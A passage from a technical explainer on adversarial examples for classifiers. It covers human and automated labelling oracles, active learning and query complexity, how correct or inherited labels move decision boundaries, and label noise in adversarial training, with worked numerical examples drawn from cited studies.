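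One version of the program tried to minimize the number of pixels it changed (the $L_0$ norm). Its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Two other versions could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. Under the study's stated rule, a digit had changed class if at least 70% of the evaluators gave it the same new label. The evaluators were reliable on unmodified digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

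| Perturbation | Made by | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, few pixels | program | 55% |
| $L_\infty$, ε = 0.3 | program | 21% |
| $L_\infty$, ε = 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, ε = 0.4 | program | 37% |
| $L_\infty$, ε = 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The $L_0$ figure of 55% is probably too high for the 70% rule. The text reports 55 changed digits, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18 for what appears to be the same experiment, yet their table also has 55%. Elsewhere, both papers classify digits by the most common answer, with no threshold, and the 55% probably comes from counting that way. The 21% figure seems to have the same problem, since the text of the earlier paper gives 14 changed digits and 74 unchanged.

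At 0.4, the gap between the program and the person matters more than these discrepancies. Under the same limit, the program changed the class of 37% of the digits and the person changed 88%. Most digits therefore had an ε* below 0.4, and the program had often failed to find the change. A low success rate for an automatic search is weak evidence that a radius is safe.

The study also tested a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its prediction from the original label. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network predicted the original label 96% of the time, but its predictions matched the evaluators' labels only 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, but the detailed results give 63%, which fits the 37 digits that had changed class.) On the hand-made examples, its predictions matched people's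 labels 12% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing.

The proof was correct, but it concerned constant-in-the-ball error, which treats the original label as correct for every perturbed input. It therefore guaranteed that the network would still predict "3" after someone had turned the 3 into a 5. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the test set contains only the same kind of tidy digits as the training set. In those digits, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, although people don't read digits by counting bright pixels.

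On the digits whose class had changed, other networks built to resist perturbations also agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33% and a network trained with PGD on none. But in the 2019 version, the ordinary network also agreed on none, and on the $L_0$ examples it agreed slightly less often than the PGD-trained network (54% against 56%). The size of the difference seems to depend on which ordinary network is used for comparison.

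A change of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel is very large. The changes used against networks that classify photographs are usually much smaller, but they can still alter an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 (about 0.06) made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images from one class into another.

### Why a better distance does not solve the problem

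It is hard to tell whether a perturbed image keeps its class partly because distance is measured pixel by pixel. Jacobsen and colleagues perturb a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. A change with a Euclidean length of 24.3 is nearly invisible, while one of length 23.2 replaces the ball with a strawberry. Any radius large enough to include the nearly invisible change therefore also includes the strawberry.

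Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance would need to be aligned with the oracle to avoid this, meaning that every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Ordinary distance is not aligned in the one-dimensional example, because 0.34, an assembling movement, is 0.02 away from 0.36, a reaching movement, but 0.14 away from 0.2, another assembling movement.

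They then proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits needs only one labelled example of each digit to classify any new image. The nearest example always has the right label, because an aligned distance by definition puts an image closer to the example from its own class than to the other nine. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

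So finding the right distance can't be a first step that makes classification easy, because it already requires solving the classification problem. But most labelling schemes don't need a perfectly aligned distance. Perturbed inputs can safely inherit the label of the original input x if they stay within a radius below ε*(x), and an ordinary distance with a very small radius may meet that condition. Such a radius excludes many larger perturbations that don't change the class, such as shifting a digit by several pixels, and the model may still misclassify those.

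### Where human judgement fails

When Baum and Lang used people as the oracle in 1992, the labellers could not reliably classify the invented characters. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and reports that people's answers were very inconsistent. It adds that psychologists consider this normal, since people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

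The same difficulty affects any method that relies on expert labels for inputs near the model's decision boundary. Early in training, the model's boundary may be far from the true one, and the inputs near it are easy for a person to label. As training brings the two boundaries together, people increasingly disagree about these inputs, so an expert's labels may become less reliable as the model improves.

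Angluin and colleagues responded by letting the person answer "I don't know", written ⊥ as in the later definition of the oracle. In one version of their model, the final classifier may give these inputs any label, because the label doesn't matter if no person can classify the input. They compared this with a source that sometimes gives wrong answers. Whenever a learner can cope efficiently with wrong answers, it can also cope efficiently with "I don't know" answers, though whether the reverse holds was an open question in 1997. This result is a good reason to give labellers an "I don't know" button rather than force them to guess.

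Their analysis assumes that repeating a question always brings the same answer, so asking the same expert five times would be useless. Repetition helps only with random slips, such as pressing the wrong key. If a labeller consistently marks the end of an assembling movement too late, only a different labeller or an outside check can reveal the error.

People can also make the same mistakes as the model. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations that fooled many different vision models also influenced how people classified images shown to them for a limited time. Labellers who work fast may therefore err in the same direction as the model on inputs chosen to fool it, and a majority vote among them would not cancel the error. The study does not show that people with unlimited time make the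 same mistakes.

People cannot assign a class to some perturbed inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) added large perturbations to CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping the network's prediction correct. Five people then chose a class for each image or answered "cannot tell". Their accuracy was 85% on clean images, 63% at a straight-line distance of 5 from the original, 37% at 8, and 8% at 16. At 16, they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The network's predictions kept full confidence in the original label throughout.

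The percentages are rough because this was a pilot with 260 judgements, only 12 of them on perturbed images at the largest distance, but the decline is too steep to be chance. Such a test also needs clean images. Without them, people's 15% error rate on unperturbed 32-by-32-pixel photographs would look like an effect of the perturbation.

### What the labellers are asked

Studies have asked human judges different questions, and not all of the answers would serve as training labels. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Such a test can find a radius within which changes are invisible and so presumably don't alter the class, but it can't show how large a perturbation must be to change the class, because people often notice a perturbation long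 before it turns one object into another.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) asked five annotators to vote on whether two images showed the "same item". They were told to answer yes if the second image merely had extra or missing accessories, and no if the object was badly distorted. This comes close to asking whether an inherited label still holds, but a "no" vote doesn't identify which class, if any, the altered image now belongs to. Seeing the original may also make people more willing to recognise it in the altered version. For labelling training data, it is safer to show the perturbed input alone and ask which class it belongs to, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

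Changing one word of a text can change its class. For example, deleting "not" from a film review may reverse the verdict. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) describes a check for reading comprehension, a task in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Two annotators read the altered passage and mark the shortest stretch of text that answers the question, or leave the answer blank (which works like ⊥) if they think there is none. The researchers compare both answers with the original one, and a third annotator settles disagreements. The check confirms that the original answer is still correct after the edit. That is enough to justify the inherited label, but the rest of the passage may have changed in meaning.

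### Labels without a person

A labelling function avoids the delay and cost of asking someone, in return for an assumption about the true classes. The main options differ in what they take for granted:

| Source of the label | What it must assume | Can it answer "no valid class"? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | The root's label is right, and no perturbation in the search changes the class | No |
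| Distance threshold | The threshold is below ε*(x) for every root | No, but it can pass distant inputs to a person |
| Simulator or rule | The rule matches what people mean by the class | Yes, if its designer provides for it |
| Second model | It is right where the first model is wrong | Only if someone builds in that answer |

The root's label must also be correct, which is easy to overlook. A search that starts from roots on which the model performs poorly tends to select mislabelled ones, because a good model's prediction usually differs from a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of photographs that models misclassify, are mislabelled, though the estimate rests partly on one annotator's judgements. Copying each wrong label to ten perturbed inputs would multiply the errors.

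A distance threshold is an improvement if the labeller can set it well. The program copies the root's label to inputs inside the threshold and discards the rest or sends them to an expert. The distance from x to the nearest training example of another class is an upper limit on ε*(x). With little data, this limit is almost useless. The examples at 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.6 apart, so the limit is 0.6 for both, but the true values of ε* are 0.15 and 0.45. A single threshold for the whole dataset also has to be small enough for the root with the smallest ε*. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so a threshold that is safe for all pairs would be needlessly strict for many.

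When a task defines its classes precisely, a rule can determine the class of a perturbed input exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The class of a point on either sphere follows from its distance to the centre, so no person has to label it. They studied a classifier that ignored ten of the 500 coordinates and still scored almost 100% on test data. By changing only the ignored coordinates, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A typical point has to move about 0.7, although the spheres are only 0.3 apart.

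The same classifier also had true adversaries, all from the outer sphere, while the invariance-based examples all came from the inner one. Checking only for changed predictions would therefore have found no failures on the inner sphere. The rule revealed both kinds of failure because it gave the true class of every point on the two spheres. Few practical tasks have such a rule. For the wrist data, a rule could label a hand within 5 cm of the parts tray as "retrieving", but the label would be wrong whenever a worker's available space or habits brought the hand there for another reason.

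A second model could serve as the labelling function, since it can label any input. Borji compared several such models with the five people in his pilot. At the largest perturbation of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a second network trained on the same task classified 48.5% correctly, CLIP (a model trained to match images with text from the web) 24%, and people 8%. Both models recovered the original class in many images that people found unreadable, so as labelling functions they would have confirmed labels that no person could have given.

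The two networks had learned from the same photographs, so they could rely on the same clues. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used this overlap in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much the group's average output changed between each root and the perturbed input. They then divided that change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as they would to an image of a different class.

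But the networks may be responding to patterns people can't see that predict the class well in the data. An image can still show a cat to a person while every network in the group classifies it as a dog. Such an input is a true adversary, and a vote among the networks would mislabel it. Crawford and colleagues found that weak attacks often exploited quirks of a single network, while stronger attacks mostly worked through the shared patterns. A vote among similar networks is therefore least reliable for larger perturbations, where an inherited label is also most doubtful.

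If people check some of the second model's answers, they can at least estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose the model flags a share q of all labels as wrong. Let TPR be the share of truly wrong labels that it flags and FPR the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. The share of wrong labels is then

$$\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Hard or Mislabeled?* used two models together to flag wrong labels. On one part of ImageNet-Hard, after a correction for the annotator's own errors, they had a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.65 and a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0. The estimated share of wrong labels is (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), where q is the share flagged, so if the models flag 30% of the labels there, about 46% of all the labels are wrong. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, the TPR was 0.07 and the FPR was 0.01. The denominator is then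 only 0.06, so a change of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by about 17 points. It took human labels to find out that the models were useful on the first dataset and almost useless on the second.

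## What do correctly labelled adversarial inputs do to the decision boundary?

Suppose for now that a labelling oracle gives every added input its true class. Inputs are again numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the true class is now 0 below 0.60 and 1 from 0.60 up. (For the robot, class 0 could stand for assembling and class 1 for reaching.) The training set holds two examples, 0.20 with the label 0 and 0.70 with the label 1. The learner always puts its decision boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes, so the boundary starts at 0.45. The learner therefore misclassifies the 15% of inputs that lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

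### Three queries on a line

A search from the root 0.20 moves upwards until the prediction changes, just past 0.45. The oracle labels this input 0, which makes 0.45 and 0.70 the closest examples, and retraining moves the boundary to 0.575. Two more searches move downwards from the root 0.70. The table rounds each query to the boundary where the search stopped.

| Query | Root | True class | Kind of adversary | Closest examples afterwards | New boundary | New error |
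|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | true | 0.45 and 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.025 |
| 0.575 | 0.70 | 0 | false | 0.575 and 0.70 | 0.6375 | 0.0375 |
| 0.6375 | 0.70 | 1 | true | 0.575 and 0.6375 | 0.60625 | 0.00625 |

The gap between the closest examples halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, because each query is at the middle of the gap and becomes one of its new ends. The error can still rise, as it did from 0.025 to 0.0375 after the query at 0.575, when the boundary moved past the true threshold. But the error can never exceed half the gap, because the true threshold is somewhere in the gap and the boundary is in the middle. Five queries therefore guarantee an error below 1%, wherever in the original gap the threshold lies. A small drop in test accuracy after one round of retraining does not prove that the new labels are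 wrong.

A true adversary moves the boundary away from its root. The input at 0.45 has the same class as the root at 0.20, so that class extends past the model's original boundary. A false adversary moves the boundary towards its root. The input at 0.575 has a different class from the root at 0.70, so the root's class must begin between them. The model had already classified that input correctly, but the label still helped by ruling out every threshold below 0.575.

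A search from a root at 0.45 instead of 0.70 would have stopped at the same place, and the input found there would have been a true adversary, but the boundary would still have moved to 0.6375. When labels are correct, the choice of root affects only which inputs are searched. The difference between true and false adversaries matters when a program copies the root's label to the new input.

The perturbation radius matters even with a perfect oracle. Both roots are 0.25 from the first boundary, so a search with ε = 0.1 would not reach a point where the prediction changes, and the 15% error would remain.

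Random labels narrow the gap more slowly. After three random labels, the gap averages about 0.30, compared with 0.0625 after the three queries in the table. Matching those three queries takes about 31 random labels, and matching ten queries takes about 4,100. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a case in which about 20 chosen labels are as useful as a million random ones. The method in *Activized Learning* (2011) gives any ordinary learning algorithm the same advantage on this problem. It uses binary search to find where the classes switch in a list of m unlabelled inputs, which takes log₂(m) + 1 labels. The algorithm then does as well as it would with all m labels.

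### Why many dimensions are harder

In one dimension, the decision boundary is a single point. In two it is a curve, and for the wrist data, which have 60 dimensions, it is a 59-dimensional surface. If the boundary can have any shape, locating it separately in each column of a grid with ten divisions per coordinate takes 10 binary searches in two dimensions, 100 in three and 10⁵⁹ in sixty.

Assuming that the decision boundary has a simple shape gives limited help. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports that choosing which inputs to label gives no asymptotic improvement for flat boundaries in general. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, an earlier algorithm needs exponentially fewer labels as the required accuracy rises, but exponentially more as the number of dimensions grows. The paper proves that this growth with dimension is unavoidable,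 even for well-behaved distributions, if the learner may decline to classify an input but must never be wrong. It proposes letting the labeller also compare two inputs, which restores the savings for a broad family of distributions. To make such a comparison, an expert might judge which of two wrist movements is more clearly a reach.

The gain from choosing inputs also depends on how evenly ordinary inputs cover the boundary. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) separates two sources of savings for learners that choose their inputs and assume little about the boundary's shape. They can spread queries evenly along the boundary, where random data might miss whole stretches, and they can stop early in regions where more labels would barely reduce the error. If inputs are nearly uniform, random data already cover the boundary well, so the saving from even coverage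 disappears. Recordings of one worker doing one task are far from uniform, so they seem a good case for chosen queries.

A search that stays near its roots, the inputs it perturbs, cannot spread its queries evenly over the input space. Imagine inputs in a square with sides of length 1, where the true class changes at x₁ = 0.60 in the lower half and at x₁ = 0.30 in the upper half. All the roots have x₂ below 0.2 and the perturbation radius is 0.25, so every query has x₂ below 0.45. Correct labels can place the lower part of the model's boundary almost exactly at x₁ = 0.60. If the model continues that boundary straight up, it misclassifies every input in the upper half with x₁ between 0.30 and 0.60, which is 15% of all inputs.

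More queries around the same roots do not correct this error. Starting new searches from the labelled adversarial inputs barely helps, because the shortest path to a vertical boundary is horizontal, so each search stays at the height where it began. By contrast, ten random inputs from the whole square would have an 80% chance of including at least one that the model gets wrong.

### An oracle that labels and an oracle that searches

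A model can have a low ordinary error and still fail badly under attack. In the one-dimensional example, the last boundary was at 0.60625, so the model misclassified only the inputs between 0.60 and 0.60625, and its ordinary error was about 0.6%. The exact-in-the-ball error counts an input as an error if the model is wrong anywhere within a given radius of it. At a radius of 0.2, this error was 41%, because every input between 0.40 and 0.806 is within 0.2 of a misclassified input.

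Gourdeau and colleagues compared two kinds of query for reducing this error. With a local membership query, the learner requests the true class of one input near a training example. With a local equivalence query, it requests any input within a set distance of a training example that the model misclassifies, or confirmation that there is none. An expert who labels each input the program presents is answering membership queries.

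With or without membership queries, the robustness threshold for learning conjunctions (rules that require certain bits to be on or off) from uniformly distributed inputs is of the order of log n, where n is the number of bits in each input. The threshold is roughly the number of bits an adversary may flip before the number of training examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in n.

If a rule has 20 conditions, a random input meets all of them about once in a million times, so a model that always predicts "no" has almost no ordinary error. But a random input meets about 10 of the conditions, and an adversary who can flip 10 bits can make 59% of inputs meet all 20. The model still predicts "no" for these altered inputs, so its exact-in-the-ball error is 59%.

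To improve, the learner has to find out which bits matter, but almost every label it receives is negative, which shows only that the input failed at least one condition. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that with 2¹⁰ random examples and 2⁹ membership queries, any learner's robust error, averaged over a suitable set of possible rules, is still at least about 6%. For 30 flips, the same bound holds with about a billion examples and half a billion queries. The proof works for any query distance, so querying inputs far from the learner's examples would not remove the problem.

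Equivalence queries remove it because every counterexample is very informative. Suppose inputs have four bits, the adversary can flip two, and the true rule is "bits 1 and 3 are on". The learner starts with a rule that requires every bit to be both on and off, which no input can meet. Near the training example 0000, only 1010 meets the true rule within two flips, so the oracle returns it. The learner drops every condition that 1010 fails, which leaves "bit 1 on, bit 2 off, bit 3 on, bit 4 off". Near the example 1100, the oracle might return 1110 and then 1111, which eliminate the conditions on bits 2 and 4. The learner has then found the true rule after three counterexamples.

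The learner's rule always includes every true condition, so each counterexample removes at least one unnecessary condition. With m training examples and n bits, the learner needs at most m + 2n equivalence queries. This works for any distribution of inputs, which theorists call distribution-free learning.

Labelling inputs one at a time can't generally replace an oracle that checks a whole region for errors. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers rules that accept exactly one input. If inputs have 1,000 bits and the adversary can flip ten, there are more than 10²³ candidates around each training example, and a membership query gives the label of only one. If the model always predicts "no", a single equivalence query either returns the accepted input or confirms that it is not in the region.

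A small example shows why the oracle has to search the adversary's full radius. Suppose every training example is all zeros, the adversary can flip three bits, and the oracle checks only two. The true rule could be "bits 1 to 3 are on" or "bits 1 to 4 are on". Both reject every input with two or fewer bits on, so the oracle's answers are the same under either rule. But if the adversary turns on bits 1 to 3, the two rules give different labels, so any prediction the learner makes is wrong under one of them. The same argument rules out distribution-free robust learning for decision lists, linear classifiers, and any other class in which two rules can match throughout a small region and differ somewhere beyond it.

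However, a larger radius can increase the number of queries needed to learn a rule. Gourdeau describes rules that depend on a single unknown bit, such as "bit 7 is on", with an adversary who can flip one bit. If the learner guesses "always no", any counterexample within one flip of the all-zero example has exactly one bit on, and that bit identifies the rule. An oracle that may return any input can choose one with half the bits on, so the learner may need at least ten queries to find the right bit among 1,024.

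On a continuous scale, even an oracle with the right radius may keep returning counterexamples forever, each closer to the true boundary than the last. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore also studied adversaries of limited precision. If every counterexample must lie at least 0.01 inside the misclassified stretch, the best strategy for a threshold between 0 and 1 makes at most five mistakes. They describe this strategy as predicting the class of the nearer labelled example, which puts the boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes.

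These results mean that when a person labels wrist movements, accurate labels are not enough. Someone or something also has to find the model's errors, and a search for changed predictions misses some of them. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating the equivalence oracle by simulating an adversary that finds inputs where the model's prediction differs from the true label. The expert could take this role if they had a tool for altering a movement within the allowed radius and were asked to find an altered movement that the model gets wrong.

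The expert's failure to find an error does not confirm that the model is correct throughout the region. A verifier can prove that the model's prediction is constant within the radius. If the expert is also sure that the true class is constant there, one correctly classified example from the region shows that the model is correct everywhere in it.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives another reason to let experts search for examples. When a class fills only a short interval on a line, a learner may use most of its labels to find a first member. If a person supplies one, the learner needs only a binary search for each end of the interval. The paper's practical example is a hate speech filter. Random batches of text may contain no hate speech, but a person can find examples with a simple web search.

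They also prove that a well-posed search is at least as informative as a label. In the first step of the one-dimensional example, instead of asking for the class of 0.45, the learner could ask for an input that every threshold below 0.45 gets wrong. The expert might answer with 0.58, which leaves a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.25. If no such input exists, the threshold is at most 0.45. The request has to rule out a set of candidate models because a mistake near a single model's boundary may reveal little about other inputs. Searching usually takes more effort than labelling, so their algorithm uses both, and searches only where labels make slow progress.

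### How correct labels can raise the error

In the one-dimensional example, a correct label raised the error for one round, and the next label reduced it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that such an increase can last longer. The paper studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, in a model with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and the learning algorithm selects the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

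Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). Adding (1, 1, −1) to any input leaves its true value unchanged, because 1 − 1 = 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose true value is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), so θ₂ and θ₃ are correct but θ₁ is wrong.

When the perturbed input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct value of 1, the first two weights must add up to 1. Splitting this equally gives the smallest sum of squares, so the new weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in θ₁ has halved, but θ₂, which was right before, is now wrong.

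Whether this helps depends on how much each coordinate varies in ordinary use. Let λ₁ be the average of x₁² and λ₂ the average of x₂², and assume that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Both models have θ₃ right, so the standard error, meaning the average squared error on unperturbed inputs, is

$$\lambda_1(\theta_1-1)^2+\lambda_2(\theta_2-0)^2$$

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error is 1 before the extra example and 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 after it. For this arrangement of examples and any true weights θ*, Raghunathan and colleagues derived the exact condition under which the extra example does harm:

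$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*)$$

Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 3. In any number of dimensions, the reduction in standard error is

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v$$

where v is the change that the extra examples make to the weights, w is the change still needed to reach the true weights, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the coordinates. The term vᵀΣv is never negative, but the other one can be. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4. The reduction is therefore −1.5, which matches the rise from 1 to 2.5.

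Raghunathan and colleagues also list conditions under which the extra examples cannot increase the error. If both coordinates vary equally, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the same extra example reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. The error also cannot increase if the examples together determine every weight, or if a single extra example lies along one of the natural axes of variation, as (1, 0, 0) does here. The error can increase greatly only when the true function is considerably more complex than the model fitted without the extra examples.

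In the paper's curve-fitting example, the true function is a staircase, but a straight line through a few training points comes close to it almost everywhere. Adding perturbed copies of those points forces the fitted curve to be flat near each one, as the steps are. The smoothest curve that fits all these points then strays far from the staircase at its ends, where there are few examples. The added values are all correct, but fitting the local detail they describe distorts the curve's overall trend.

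The remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs from the ordinary distribution. A program trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then trains a new model to fit both sets and to keep its predictions stable under the allowed perturbations. In the three-weight example, the new model must have θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Among the models that meet these requirements, the method picks the one whose predictions on ordinary inputs are closest to those of the first model, which means minimising

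$$\theta_1^2+9\theta_2^2$$

The result is (0.9, 0.1, 1), with a standard error of 0.1. In the unlabelled inputs, x₂ varies much more than x₁, so the method keeps the weight on x₂ small. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. Robust self-training's error under perturbation is also no higher than its own standard error.

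They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with networks of the time, using 500,000 extra unlabelled images and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

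Robust self-training recovered more than half of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost and also improved resistance to attack. Some of the gain presumably came from having more images, since ordinary self-training also improved on ordinary training. At this radius, robust self-training reached 91.8% accuracy on ordinary images, still below the 95.2% from ordinary training, so the guarantee from linear regression did not carry over. At smaller radii, it beat ordinary training on ordinary images for every size of labelled set. The improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with little labelled data as with a lot.

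Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised it from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Where accuracy did fall, the loss shrank as the labelled training set grew, which suggests that scarce data were part of the cause.

With very little data, adversarial training can even make a network less resistant to attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked with masks covering two-by-two squares of pixels. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced the error under attack when there were enough examples but increased it when the subsets were small.

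### Training on an unusual mix of inputs

Inputs near the decision boundary can be a small and unusual part of the inputs a model receives in use. After three queries in the one-dimensional example, four of the five training examples lie between 0.45 and 0.70, a range that contains only a quarter of all inputs. This imbalance does no harm in the example, because some threshold classifies every input correctly and a single correct label is enough to rule out a wrong threshold. When no available model classifies every input correctly, training has to accept some mistakes to avoid others, and the mix of training examples determines which mistakes it accepts.

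Dasgupta gives an example with four groups of inputs along a line. Group A holds 45% of the inputs, all of class 0. Group B holds 5%, all of class 1. Group C holds another 5%, with its lower half in class 0 and its upper half in class 1. Group D holds the remaining 45%, all of class 1. The best threshold lies between A and B and misclassifies only the lower half of C, for an error of 2.5%.

A small random sample may well contain nothing from B; with ten examples, the chance of this is 60%. The learner then puts its first threshold roughly midway between A and D, which is inside C. If it always queries the unlabelled input nearest its threshold, every later query comes from C. The threshold settles in the middle of C and misclassifies all of B, so the error stays at 5% no matter how many correct labels the learner gets.

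The better methods that Dasgupta surveys keep track of every threshold consistent with the labels so far, and query any input that those thresholds would label differently. They would therefore query B too, because some of those thresholds lie below it. The program also fills in the label for any input that all the remaining thresholds would label the same way, so the training set keeps the natural mix of inputs.

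These methods still save fewer labels when no model fits perfectly. If the best available model has error ν, the bounds in Dasgupta's survey imply that a learner that chooses its inputs may save only a factor of about 1/ν over random labelling. With a best error of 5%, that is about 20 times fewer labels, and the saving does not keep growing as the required accuracy rises. In high dimensions, selecting inputs near the boundary can do worse than selecting them at random, even when every label is correct. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, by Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang, proves this for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

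Mixing random examples into the training set may not be a sufficient safeguard. Suppose the learner in the four-group example has labels for 100 random examples and 100 queries near the middle of C. A threshold in the middle of C misclassifies about five of these 200 examples, all from B. The best threshold, between A and B, misclassifies about 52, because roughly half of the queries came from the lower half of C. Training to minimise mistakes on this set would therefore keep the worse threshold.

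Weighting each example by how common such inputs are would restore the balance for real inputs. But an invented input that never occurs in use would get a weight of zero, which would discard the examples the search was meant to supply. A more flexible model avoids the conflict in this case because it can fit B and both halves of C at once. A few random examples from B would then correct the mistake.

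## What happens when adversarial inputs get the wrong label?

In the one-dimensional example, the true class changes from 0 to 1 at 0.60, and the training set starts with 0.20 (class 0) and 0.70 (class 1). Three correctly labelled queries moved the learner's decision boundary from 0.45 to 0.60625. One wrong label among those queries could have permanently kept the boundary away from 0.60.

### One wrong label on a line

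Suppose the first query goes as before, so 0.45 gets the label 0 and the boundary moves to 0.575. The second search starts from the root 0.70 and stops at 0.575, where the true class is 0. If the program copies the root's label, it labels the new example 1. The closest examples of the two classes are then 0.45 and 0.575, so the boundary moves to 0.5125 and the error is 8.75%. With the correct label, the boundary would move to 0.6375 and the error would be 3.75%.

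Later queries can't repair this. Each search stops at the current boundary, which always lies between the closest examples, so every later query falls between 0.45 and 0.575, where all inputs belong to class 0. If an expert labels them correctly, the boundary climbs towards 0.575, leaving a permanent error of 2.5%. If the program keeps copying labels, the boundary's final position depends on the roots. Labels copied from class 1 roots move it down towards 0.45, and labels copied from class 0 roots move it up towards 0.575. A copied label depends only on the side from which the search started, so it adds no information about the true threshold.

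Experts can make the same kind of mistake. If the expert mislabels the first query, 0.45, as class 1, the closest examples of opposite classes are 0.20 and 0.45, and every later boundary lies between them. Even if all later labels are correct, the boundary only moves back towards 0.45, where it was before the expert labelled anything.

In this example, when all later labels are correct, the boundary ends up at the mislabelled input, so the permanent error is the distance from that input to the true threshold. The error is 15% for a mistake on the first query and 0.6% for a mistake on the fourth, at 0.60625. Mistakes tend to do the most damage early, while the model's boundary is far from the true one. People also find these early inputs the easiest to label, which gives some protection when a person does the labelling, but not when a program copies labels.

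A wrong label far from the boundary does much less harm. Suppose that after the three correct queries someone labels 0.90 as class 0. No threshold now fits every example, but a learner that minimises mistakes leaves its boundary between 0.575 and 0.6375, because that contradicts one label and moving the boundary past 0.90 would contradict two. At the boundary, there are no nearby labels to contradict a wrong one, which is also why the input was worth querying.

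A few random examples can expose the error, because any correctly labelled example between 0.45 and 0.60 contradicts the expert's wrong label at 0.45. Asking a second person about the queries that move the boundary furthest also guards against mistakes.

### Inherited labels as label noise

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat the true label as a probability distribution because people often disagree about what an image shows. If nine people in ten call a picture a cat and one calls it a dog, the distribution is 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog. A perturbation that makes the cat slightly more dog-like might change this to 0.8 and 0.2, but adversarial training still gives the perturbed image the original label, "cat". Dong and colleagues argue that this mismatch is a form of label noise, even when every original label is right.

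They define the label noise in a training set D of N examples as the share of assigned labels ỹ that differ from the true labels y:

$$p_e(D)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\tilde y_i\neq y_i)$$

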